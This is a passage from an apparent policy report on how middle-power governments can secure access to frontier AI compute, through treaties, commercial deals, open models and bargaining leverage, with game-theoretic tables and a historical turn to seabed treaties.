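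Access would then be an inducement for every other country. Most of them could not build a frontier model anyway, so they would give up little by agreeing not to, and others would gain little from their restraint. But among middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, some would be next in line if the two leaders stopped. These middle powers could reasonably demand a large, specified amount of compute in return for giving up a joint frontier project.

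### Whether states would accept two classes of member

Belfield expects critics to make the same complaint about his agreement as about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He thinks large buyers without effective AI regulation, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, might resent limits on their imports. Any state that met the standards would be allowed to train frontier models under his scheme, but the cost would exclude most of them.

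The stricter draft is more equal than the nuclear treaty in one respect. Its ban on large training runs would also bind the United States and China, while the nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons. But the United States and China would have vetoes that no other member had, and other states could join the Executive Council only if both agreed. American and Chinese companies would also keep running the best existing models.

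States might tolerate limits and inspection more easily if they were temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds that they mainly specify how a single state can leave, and that none sets out the conditions under which the whole treaty ends. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

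Four months may be enough for members to respond to a new competitor outside the agreement. It would be very short if the departing member had spent years importing chips under the agreement, because it would keep those chips. Suppliers would probably respond to this risk by offering computing capacity abroad instead of chips, or by insisting on off-switches. Either would make access less secure for members that intended to stay.

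The poorest countries might still accept, because they are far from the frontier and reserved capacity would give them computing power they could not otherwise afford. Middle powers that plan to develop frontier AI would be giving up much more, so they would have reason to hold out for a seat on the governing council and a fixed date for reviewing the limits.

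## Buying access without a treaty

Most countries get their AI without any agreement between governments. People subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, companies pay by the token (a short piece of text, often part of a word), and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model for free. A government that finds alliances, shared chips or inspection too burdensome could keep buying access instead.

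### Why a treaty may be unnecessary

People who think countries can buy access without a treaty expect AI to become abundant. Developers compete for customers, investors keep paying for new data centres, and models as capable as last year's get cheaper. If that continues, agreements to share compute will be redundant, because the recipients could buy what they need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. With a rival that close, the leading model's developer can't raise its prices very far.

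A treaty written early may also secure the wrong thing. A tax office with paper files would probably gain more from digitising them and training its staff than from reserved chips. The main threat to a country's supply can also change. In early 2025, when the United States planned to cap chip exports country by country, a worried government would probably have asked for chips. The most serious interruption since then, in June 2026, affected access to models, not chips. A company can replace a two-year cloud contract when it expires, but amending a treaty usually requires the other parties' consent.

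*Cut Off*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects the belief in abundance. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but each answer from a frontier model occupies chips that could serve someone else. A large foreign market therefore has less influence over AI developers than it had over Microsoft. Falling costs don't solve the problem, because this year's best model becomes cheap only after a better and more expensive one has appeared. Abundance is a reasonable expectation only for users who can wait a year instead of using the newest model.

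### Competing on adoption

In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers should stop competing to build frontier AI because they were never going to win. These countries have working bureaucracies and advanced industries, and could still lead in adapting frontier AI to both. A country that redesigned its courts or hospitals around AI might gain more than the country that built the model.

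Leicht and Ball leave four large questions open: how to reform public services, which scarce links in the AI economy a country could provide, how to support citizens when income moves from wages to capital, and how to support them when it moves from importing countries to the countries that build AI. An importer can use the technology, but much of the profit, and the tax on it, stays abroad.

They leave open which arrangements could "durably guarantee" access to imported frontier AI, so even the adoption-first argument depends on a secure supply. That argument shows that access alone would achieve little, but it doesn't show that sharing is redundant.

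Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* explains why pursuing self-sufficiency could backfire. In its scenario, a government tells public bodies to buy domestic models, then raises barriers to foreign ones. Companies using weaker AI lose customers abroad and ask for protection too, until much of the economy depends on it. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, and today's ageing middle powers are not. This is a good argument against forcing firms to use domestic models, but a weaker one against owning chips, which can also run foreign models.

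### Importing frontier AI on good terms

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes long-term framework agreements between governments and the major developers. Each would provide AI for the government itself and set minimum conditions for the contracts that private firms sign. Ordinary commercial access, such as a monthly subscription, is too unstable for this purpose because young companies keep changing their prices and the models they offer.

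Leicht recommends different precautions for three risks. A supplier might gradually raise prices, which a buyer can limit by keeping its systems easy to move to another model. A supplier short of chips might cut back service to foreign customers, so a country should buy from data centres in several places and have some capacity at home. For the worst case, a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a second-tier developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback for allies.

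In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), recorded on 19 June, Leicht advises governments to sign deals with companies, because one with Washington could collapse over an unrelated quarrel. A country would offer sites and power for data centres, and in return demand access to any model on sale in the United States. If Washington later tried to restrict access, the companies would lobby to protect their investment.

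The events of that month give this theory mixed support, because lobbying could not prevent the cut-off, though it may help to shorten one. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreign customers, yet it withdrew two models within hours of the Commerce Department's order. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after working with the company, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials.

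Leicht concedes that imports are a hedge. If the frontier matters as much as he fears and the United States proves unreliable, middle powers would be safe only with a frontier model of their own. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, plus another $100 billion for every six months of delay, and doubts that any treasury would pay its share.

### The case for keeping some capacity

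Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, meaning plans to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. It acknowledges that no country can be self-sufficient and describes four strategies. A state can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands has with chip-making machines. It can also align with one superpower, pool resources with other states, or hedge by combining several suppliers with selected strengths of its own.

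Chatham House's example of hedging is Japan, which uses Nvidia chips and American clouds while paying for Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House recommends that hedgers set aside money and negotiate with alternative suppliers before a crisis, so they can switch quickly. It also warns about selling promising companies. Britain welcomed Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, but Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss.

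Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls for middle powers to have enough capacity, portability (the ability to move data and software to another supplier) and choice "to prevent dependence from becoming subordination". It recommends concentrating on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American platforms are less established. China is already strong in these areas and its products are cheaper, so the paper favours systems such as power grids and hospitals, whose owners may care more about who controls the software than about its price.

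Japan's Noetra project follows this approach. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it, and it plans a general model around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. South Korea has domestic consortia compete for public support. According to its science ministry, South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Both countries' strategies have a better chance than a national chatbot would because they started with industries that could use the results.

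Both countries still depend on American suppliers. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries, often with the national telephone company as operator. Microsoft sells a cloud service whose customers keep the encryption keys outside its systems. Microsoft can't read their data, but they still lose service if the cloud shuts down. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such products often rearrange dependence on the same companies instead of removing it.

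### Where these authors disagree

All of these papers argue that self-sufficiency is impossible, that buyers should be able to change suppliers, and that they should keep some capacity at home for the most sensitive work. They disagree mainly about how good the AI has to be. Leicht expects competition to become so close that a company or security service with the second-best model often loses. Brookings thinks that in critical infrastructure, reliability, operating data and legal control can matter more than the quality of the model, so an adapted open model may be good enough.

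This leads to opposite advice on public purchasing. Brookings wants governments to commit a fixed share of spending in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, to give middle-power suppliers a dependable market. EU public bodies alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Leicht sees rules that favour local suppliers as the first step towards isolation. Chatham House would require systems to work with several suppliers' products, which leaves American companies free to compete.

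They also differ on whom to sign with. Chatham House advises states that align with a superpower to seek bilateral agreements that guarantee access and specify when either side may suspend it. Leicht trusts the companies' commercial interest more than a promise from Washington.

Leicht's view of quality is most convincing for cyber defence. In the interview he concedes that a lead of a few months may matter little when a new product takes 24 months to leave the factory. Brookings' plan suits such industries. A government could reasonably import the best models for its security services and accept older ones for its railways.

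### How far open models trail

Open (or open-weight) models are the obvious fallback if a supplier raises prices or stops selling. Researchers usually measure how far they lag behind closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability on 3 December. Epoch AI calculated an average lag for the first months of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* page gives a separate figure for cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has also measured cyber skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests, eight of them with unpublished questions.

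| What the test covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
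| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that developers of open models train partly on the public questions, so the lag in real work may be longer than the headline figures. But the private figure may be too high. Some testers ran Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and this can make the models perform slightly worse. The data also seem to predate Kimi K3, released in July. A fair estimate of the lag in late 2026 is three to four months for general use and six to seven for cyber defence. A country that refuses Chinese models is about three months further behind in general use.

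Whether the lag is growing is less clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that it had widened slightly since October 2025, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its files became public on 4 November. Leicht expects the lag to grow, because developers of cheaper models train them partly on the answers of leading models, and the leading companies have begun to restrict access.

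The supply of new open models also depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, choosing to publish them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If publication stopped, countries could keep the models they already had, but they would fall further behind each month.

### Running an open model without many chips

The smallest open models need hardly any compute. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about running a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on a laptop.

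The best open models are about a hundred times larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). Stored at one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes per chip. Compression could halve that, but the chips also need working memory, so running one copy takes roughly 20 to 40 H100s. Renting them for a year at $3 per chip-hour would cost $0.5–1 million, which almost any government could afford.

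Serving many people takes far more. Amazon Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, which takes about 110 billion calculations. At 5% of its peak speed, a cautious assumption for this kind of work, an H100 produces about 900 tokens a second. A hundred chips could then supply 1,800 users or AI agents at once with 50 tokens a second each, which would be enough for a ministry whose staff ask occasional questions.

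It would not be enough for an economy that relies on agents. If 10 million workers each had one agent running continuously, the country would need about 550,000 H100s, two and a half times the minimum that Europe's seven gigafactories must have when they open. Newer chips and smaller models would reduce the number considerably. At $3 an hour each, renting the H100s would cost about $1,450 per worker each year. A rich country could pay that if enough chips were available to rent.

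A country can also pay a specialised host to run open models. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Using a host makes it easy to change models, but a host can run short of chips like any other cloud company, and Fireworks is subject to American law. A small country can keep essential services running on its own machines, but wide use of AI still depends on access to much more compute.

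### What would show whether buying is enough

The clearest evidence against relying on the market is that sellers sometimes refuse to sell, which has already happened several times in 2026. The first customers for Anthropic's Mythos model in April included no company or government outside the United States. According to Leicht, a few American firms had had access for two months by late May. ORF Middle East pointed out that foreign banks and their regulators could not compel Anthropic to sell.

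The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic followed in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to models unprecedented. OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and all of these cases involved new models that raised security concerns. Such restrictions would be much more worrying if they became routine for ordinary business software.

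Delays are easiest to judge by comparing them with how far open models lag behind closed ones. A foreign company that gets a closed model two months after its American competitors is slightly better off than one using the best open model. If the usual delay grew beyond three or four months, paying for the closed model would have little advantage over downloading an open one for free.

Price discrimination would be harder to detect. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. To check, a government could record the price, release date and usage limits of each leading model at home and in the United States. It would need more than the price because foreign customers could pay the same list price but get lower usage limits or an older version.

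Rationing may come next. Epoch AI found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The warning sign would be American customers keeping their service while foreign customers with similar contracts lost theirs; a shortage that raised prices for everyone would be ordinary market behaviour. The GAIN Act proposed giving American buyers first refusal on American chips, and Leicht thinks Washington could apply the same idea to tokens.

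Buying access would look sufficient if suppliers released several generations of models to foreign and American customers on the same day and on equal terms, and if open models stayed within a few months of the most advanced models. Most of this evidence should come from a period when computing power is scarce, because a supplier with spare capacity has little reason to turn customers away. Governments that wait for this evidence are betting that they could still negotiate a good agreement later.

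## Whether bargaining power shrinks as ownership concentrates

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if governments will still have bargaining power when it arrives. The main reason to doubt that they will is that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute keeps growing, and had reached 71% by the end of 2025. But a company's bargaining power depends on how well each side would do without a deal, so owning more chips does not automatically increase it.

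### What each side would get without a deal

In economics, a party's outside option is what it gets if negotiations fail. No party will accept a deal that gives it less, so the parties bargain over what is left after each gets the value of its outside option. The simplest assumption is that they split the remainder equally.

Suppose an owner of compute and a group of other states can produce benefits worth 100 by working together. The owner brings chips, and the others bring sites, electricity, chip-making machines and customers. Without a deal, the owner could get 40 and the other states 20, so a deal adds 40. Each side takes half of that gain, which gives the other states 20 more, or 40 in total.

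A few years later the owner has built power plants at home and found other suppliers, so it could get 80 alone. The other states now run their public services on its models and would get only 5 without them. A deal adds 15, so the other states receive 12.5.

| Situation | Owner alone | Other states alone | Gain from a deal | Owner receives | Other states receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early negotiation | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
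| Owner has pulled ahead | 80 | 5 | 15 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Owner has built on the others' soil | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |

With an equal split, the other states lose half a point for each point added to the owner's outside option and gain half a point for each point added to their own. Of the 27.5 points they lose in the second row, 20 come from the improvement in the owner's outside option.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether the shared reserve of chips that García-Herrero and Dutta recommend is worth its cost. Suppose the reserve raised the other states' outside option from 5 to 15. They would gain 10 if talks failed, but only 5 if talks succeeded, because their share of the deal would rise from 12.5 to 17.5. A reserve that cost 8 would therefore be a good investment for a state that expected to be cut off, but not for one sure of getting a deal.

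The example keeps the total at 100, although AI will probably become much more valuable. If every number in the second row were ten times larger, the other states would receive 125, about three times what they got in the early deal, even though their share fell from 40% to 12.5%. A government that mainly wants better hospitals might not mind the smaller share, but one that worries about military or commercial rivals has more reason to care about it.

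Ownership can also concentrate without leaving other states with worse alternatives. As long as Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete for customers, a country that dislikes one company's terms can go to another. Concentration weakens other states most when the sellers act together, or when one government can give orders to all of them. American export controls already give Washington that power, so its policy probably matters more to other states than whether the five companies hold 65% or 75% of the world's compute.

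Buyers can also weaken their own bargaining position by becoming dependent on AI suppliers. García-Herrero and Dutta compare this with dependence on the dollar. A country can rewrite its trade contracts in another currency fairly cheaply, but it cannot quickly replace the models, clouds and chips that its courts and tax offices run on. They expect countries to become locked in within a few years, whereas the dollar system took decades to become established. They do not measure how quickly lock-in happens, and a government can slow it by keeping its systems easy to move.

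### After the owner has invested

The last row of the table is an example of the obsolescing bargain, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before a foreign company invests, it can choose among countries, so a government that wants a mine has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has dug the mine, the mine cannot be moved. The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or seize the business. Local firms may also have learned enough to run the mine themselves.

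In the example, the owner could have earned 40 by building elsewhere, but once the data centre is finished, it would keep only 10 if it left. The host states could still get 20 alone. A deal now adds 70 to what the two sides would get without one, and the hosts receive 55, more than they would have received from a deal made before construction.

Vernon's idea fitted the nationalisations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s, but companies could sometimes protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs out, cancelling new investment and getting the American government to intervene.

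The pattern is much weaker in manufacturing, especially in high-technology industries. A company that keeps bringing new products and methods gives the host a reason to treat it well. One study that Eden and colleagues describe found that Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers when the companies were trying to enter the market. The carmakers gained bargaining power after they arrived, as they built ties with local firms and promised more technology.

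A host has little hold over a data centre's owner during construction. The building and its grid connection cannot move, but chips and other computing equipment account for about 80% of the capital cost, according to bank research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and they usually arrive at the end of construction. The host's bargaining power peaks when the building is full of new chips, then declines as they age, because only the owner or another foreign supplier can provide the next ones. In this respect, a data centre resembles a mine for a few years and a car factory after that. The 55 in the table is best understood as a temporary peak.

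Companies know about this risk and can protect themselves by building in phases, insisting on foreign arbitration, or choosing a country whose investment treaties limit what the government can change later. Some hosts give up their bargaining power to win the project. India has offered foreign data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100-megawatt site. Raising taxes is the easiest way for a host to exploit a sunk investment, and India has promised not to do so for a period that covers several generations of chips.

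### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Another argument for early agreement is that neither side yet knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could promise each other that whoever first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. A country that had already won would no longer have this reason to share.

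A guaranteed 20% of power and a 20% chance of all of it give a state the same share on average, so the state will prefer the guarantee only if power has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional percentage point is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is the square root of its percentage. The guaranteed 20% is then worth about 4.5, while the gamble is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 4%. With constant returns, the state would be indifferent. With increasing returns, such as a value equal to the square of the percentage, the gamble would be worth as much as a guaranteed share of about 45%, and the state would refuse the deal.

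For wealth, diminishing returns are a safe assumption. Economists measure them with an index that is zero when returns are constant and 0.5 when value grows with the square root of wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American federal guidelines that use 1.4 for people's incomes, which implies a much stronger preference for a guaranteed share over a gamble than the square root does. They add that superintelligence could create so much wealth that a modest share would exceed anything a country could hope to gain by fighting for more.

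Power over other states may be different. A fifth of the world's resources can provide much of the medicine and economic growth a government wants, but a government that fears a rival may see little use in that share if the rival holds the rest and can later demand more.

In the square-root example, a contender with an 80% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, and its opponent would accept any above 4%. That leaves 32 percentage points to negotiate over. This range shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer, so the timing of negotiations matters.

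| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50 points |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32 points |
| 95% | 90% | 0.3% | 9.5 points |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2 points |

This is a good argument for talks between Washington and Beijing, but a weaker one for Australia or Brazil. A country with almost no chance of winning the race is already in the bottom row, and negotiating sooner will not move it up. Middle powers are, however, uncertain about which resources will be scarce. The Netherlands cannot be sure that the world will still need its lithography machines in ten years, while the United States might not find enough electricity. They could insure each other by agreeing now to exchange long-term supplies of machines, power and compute, while each still faces a risk.

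### Whether the owner would keep its promise

It is easy to promise to share computing power before the race is over, when both sides want the deal, but one side will have reason to break it once it has grown stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows when it prevents agreement. Powell writes mainly about war, though he finds the same logic in coups and struggles between political parties.

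Extending the compute example to two years shows the problem. The owner could get 40 alone in the first year and 80 in the second. It would like to promise the other states 40 each year. But keeping that promise in the second year would leave the owner with 60, when it could get 80 by walking away, so the most it can credibly offer for that year is 20.

The owner can solve this by giving the other states most of their share early. If it gives them 60 in the first year and 20 in the second, they still receive the same 80 in total. It could do this by installing chips at the start or paying in advance, instead of promising capacity later. A shift in power therefore need not prevent a deal, as long as the owner can deliver enough while it still needs its partners.

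Bargaining fails when the owner cannot give the other states enough soon enough. Suppose the other states could withhold their machines today and secure 65 a year. The owner would get 25, and the dispute would waste the remaining 10. The other states would accept a deal only if it gave them at least 130 over the two years. The owner can credibly offer all 100 in the first year but only 20 in the second, a total of 120. The other states would therefore withhold the machines, although a deal that everyone trusted would have left both sides better off.

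Powell's general condition for this failure is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides could secure by acting alone from a given date, B is the total value of present and future benefits, and δ discounts the future. The left side measures how much stronger the rising side becomes in one period, and the right side measures what the two would gain by agreeing. In the example, with no discounting, the owner's position improves by 30 while agreement is worth only 20. If the same shift had taken ten years, the gains from each year's cooperation could probably have offset it.

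According to the political scientist Tingley, a declining party has a stronger incentive to choose conflict now if it values the future more or thinks a bad period is more likely to come.

### Why lasting deals are harder to strike

Governments may find it difficult to sign a long agreement soon, even though that is the obvious response if power is shifting towards the owner. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains this difficulty. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, each holding out for the one it prefers. They then have to keep the agreement even though each could gain in the short run by cheating.

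When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have less reason to cheat, because cheating puts more future cooperation at risk. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they would benefit from those terms for longer. Fearon finds that states agree sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a short time.

The delays can be long. In one version of the model, neither side knows how much a delay harms the other, and the state that holds out longer gets the whole disputed benefit. States that discount the future by 10% a year then take about eleven years on average to agree, compared with about five if they discount it by 20%. They settle much faster when less is at stake. If the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, states with a 10% discount rate agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest outcome the model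 allows.

These results depend on there being only two possible deals. Real negotiators can compromise, and Fearon accepts that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when they can. Some models that allow many compromises predict immediate agreement, while others still predict long standoffs. His historical evidence also comes mostly from negotiations over arms, trade and money, so it points to a risk for compute negotiations more than it predicts their outcome.

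In Fearon's model, the state that loses least from delay usually gets its way because it can wait longer. During a chip shortage, the owner of the chips is likely to have that advantage, since it can sell to someone else while a government without compute falls further behind. Holding out for a permanent guarantee could therefore leave that government worse off. Powell's argument implies that promises about the distant years of such a guarantee are also the least believable. A five-year agreement that delivered chips in the first year might be quicker to sign and worth more than a thirty-year promise.

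### What other states can offer or withhold

Powell's and Fearon's arguments matter only if other states have something the owner needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list many such assets held by America's partners, and the table adds a rough judgement of how long each might last. These periods reflect how long it takes to build factories, power supplies and rival products, and nobody has measured them precisely.

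| Asset | Main holders outside the United States | What would weaken it | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | A rival machine or another way to print chips | 5–10 years or more |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | New factories in the United States | 5–10 years |
| Specialised memory | South Korea | Expansion by the American firm Micron, or the end of the shortage | 2–5 years |
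| Electricity and sites | Canada, Nordic countries, Gulf states, Australia | Faster grid connections and on-site power in the United States | 2–5 years |
| Capital | Gulf states, Norway, Japan, EU | AI companies' growing profits | Could fade quickly |
| Customers | EU, India, Japan | Dependence that makes refusing AI too costly | Fades as adoption spreads |

Chip-making machines and factories are the hardest to replace. In the scenarios described earlier, chip manufacturing stays concentrated until at least 2032. But withholding access to these machines or factories would work slowly and be hard to target. Factories could keep using the lithography machines they already had, so a Dutch ban would mainly affect future production. It would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt Nvidia's customers. And the United States could retaliate, since it makes advanced chip-making equipment and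 chip design software, and has already withheld the software from China.

A government can also lose an advantage by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Lithography machines are harder to replace than chemicals, but restricting them creates the same incentive to develop alternatives. A government gets the most from such an advantage by trading continued supply for continued access, without stopping shipments.

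Liu also points to less well-known links in the supply chain. Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon, although China produces more raw silicon than any other country. Countries can build new positions in the chain, but slowly. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% over ten years. If compute keeps growing at close to its present rate, a country starting now would gain its advantage long after the most important negotiations.

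Capital is more plentiful. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US economic output. A foreign fund that offers $10 billion may be welcome but is unlikely to secure a guaranteed share of compute unless the companies' profits fall or they find it harder to borrow.

Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers have not tried to use their leverage. He says the American diffusion rule provoked no serious response from the leaders of most affected governments. The United Arab Emirates did recognise that it had money and energy to trade, and he thinks American interest in a deal with the country was the immediate reason Washington scrapped the rule. He is less hopeful about threats, calling controls on ASML's machines a "desperation move" and arguing that regulation that slowed the spread of AI abroad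 would still leave American developers their home market.

The Emirati case is evidence that concentrated ownership alone does not decide the outcome. American companies owned most of the world's chips throughout, yet the country improved its terms because it had something they wanted at the time. The case does not show that a country without oil wealth could do the same.

### What a fast site is worth

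Electricity and sites are the advantages most available to ordinary countries, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer a way to estimate their monetary value. They model the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries, accounting for construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue.

Speed matters more than any other local condition tested. A year's delay would cost an American site of this size about $550 million, or 5.5% of its roughly $10 billion total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. Delay is expensive because the lost months come at the start, when the chips are newest and a full site earns nearly $200 million a month.

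The time from approval to the first working chips is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough averages from completed and announced projects, and they leave out early land planning. The Emirati figure predates the war with Iran. If a long conflict delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall from first place to sixth.

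On average, projects take two months less in the UAE than in the United States, and most other countries are slower than both. Other countries' advantage in speed depends on the United States becoming more congested. If the typical American project took a year longer, the United States would drop from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Such delays are plausible because large transformers already take more than two years to arrive in North America, and one major maker of gas turbines has sold out through 2028.

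The bargaining power that Canada or Finland could gain from spare grid capacity may not last. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and the EU could fit in some 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the sites cut their demand on the grid just 1% of the time. That is roughly the forecast capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2030. A change in grid rules could therefore make the capacity that Canada or Finland would be selling much less scarce.

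The model also suggests how much compute a host could demand for letting a site open sooner. If a Finnish site could open a year before the best American alternative, and Finland and the company split the $550 million equally, Finland would get $275 million, or about six weeks of the site's output at opening prices. That would be useful to universities and public services, but it is far less than a tenth of the data centre's capacity over its whole life. For a site ten times as large, the sum would be about ten times larger but still a small share of the site's output.

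A host country could ask for much more if the company had no alternative site at any price. Power shortages might become severe enough to rule out American sites, but several countries would then compete for the same investment. Companies would find it harder to play hosts off against one another if the hosts agreed on a common minimum, such as a fixed share of each site's capacity for public use.

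### An agreement that weakens as compute grows

Growing compute can undermine an agreement even when nobody's share changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the country that is behind secretly restarts, it can use all the chips it has added, so it catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years.

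The other country has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. Inspectors need only a high enough chance of detecting cheating to make it not worth the risk, which in Gan's example means a 32% chance before the cheat catches up. As the time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same odds, and monitoring costs more. Eventually it costs more than either country gains from the pause. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months, when catching up takes 6.9 months.

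| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The second country has as much compute as the first | Never worth starting |

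The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. No evidence could supply the payoffs, so Gan chose them: pausing together is worth 2.5 to each country, racing 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. In the main example, compute doubles every six months, somewhat faster than the world's stock of AI chips grew in 2025, and the country that is behind has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the pause may last only 12.4 months. When Gan replaces the chosen risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones from the same paper's model of AI development, the pause is worth keeping only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

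Most of this does not apply to a simple promise of compute. The danger in Gan's model is that one country advances in secret, whereas a hospital whose AI service stops will know within minutes. Better inspection would not restore the service. Each country in the model can also threaten to restart its own programme, but a recipient with no chips cannot make a similar threat. The 18.9-month figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how long a company or government would keep supplying its partners.

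Gan's result matters for agreements that grant access in exchange for limits on AI development. Supporters of these agreements assume that inspectors can enforce the limits for as long as the access lasts. If compute keeps growing, enforcement could become too expensive within a few years, even if every member had kept its word. Suppliers would then lose their reason to provide access, and recipients that had given up their own AI projects would need a separate guarantee that access would continue.

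## What seabed, space and satellite treaties show about timing

In theory, governments have reason to settle access to compute early, while the owners of compute still need governments, but also to distrust promises about distant years. Enough time has passed to see how such promises turned out in negotiations between the 1960s and the 1980s over seabed minerals, the Moon, positions for satellites and satellite telephone links. Only a few countries could use any of these at the time, and the others signed in the hope of a share.

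### Minerals on the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, especially between Hawaii and Mexico. When the UN conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973, only a few groups of companies, all from industrial countries, were developing equipment to collect them. One group raised about 800 tonnes in a 1978 trial. The nodules lie outside national waters, so developing countries could argue that they belonged to everyone.

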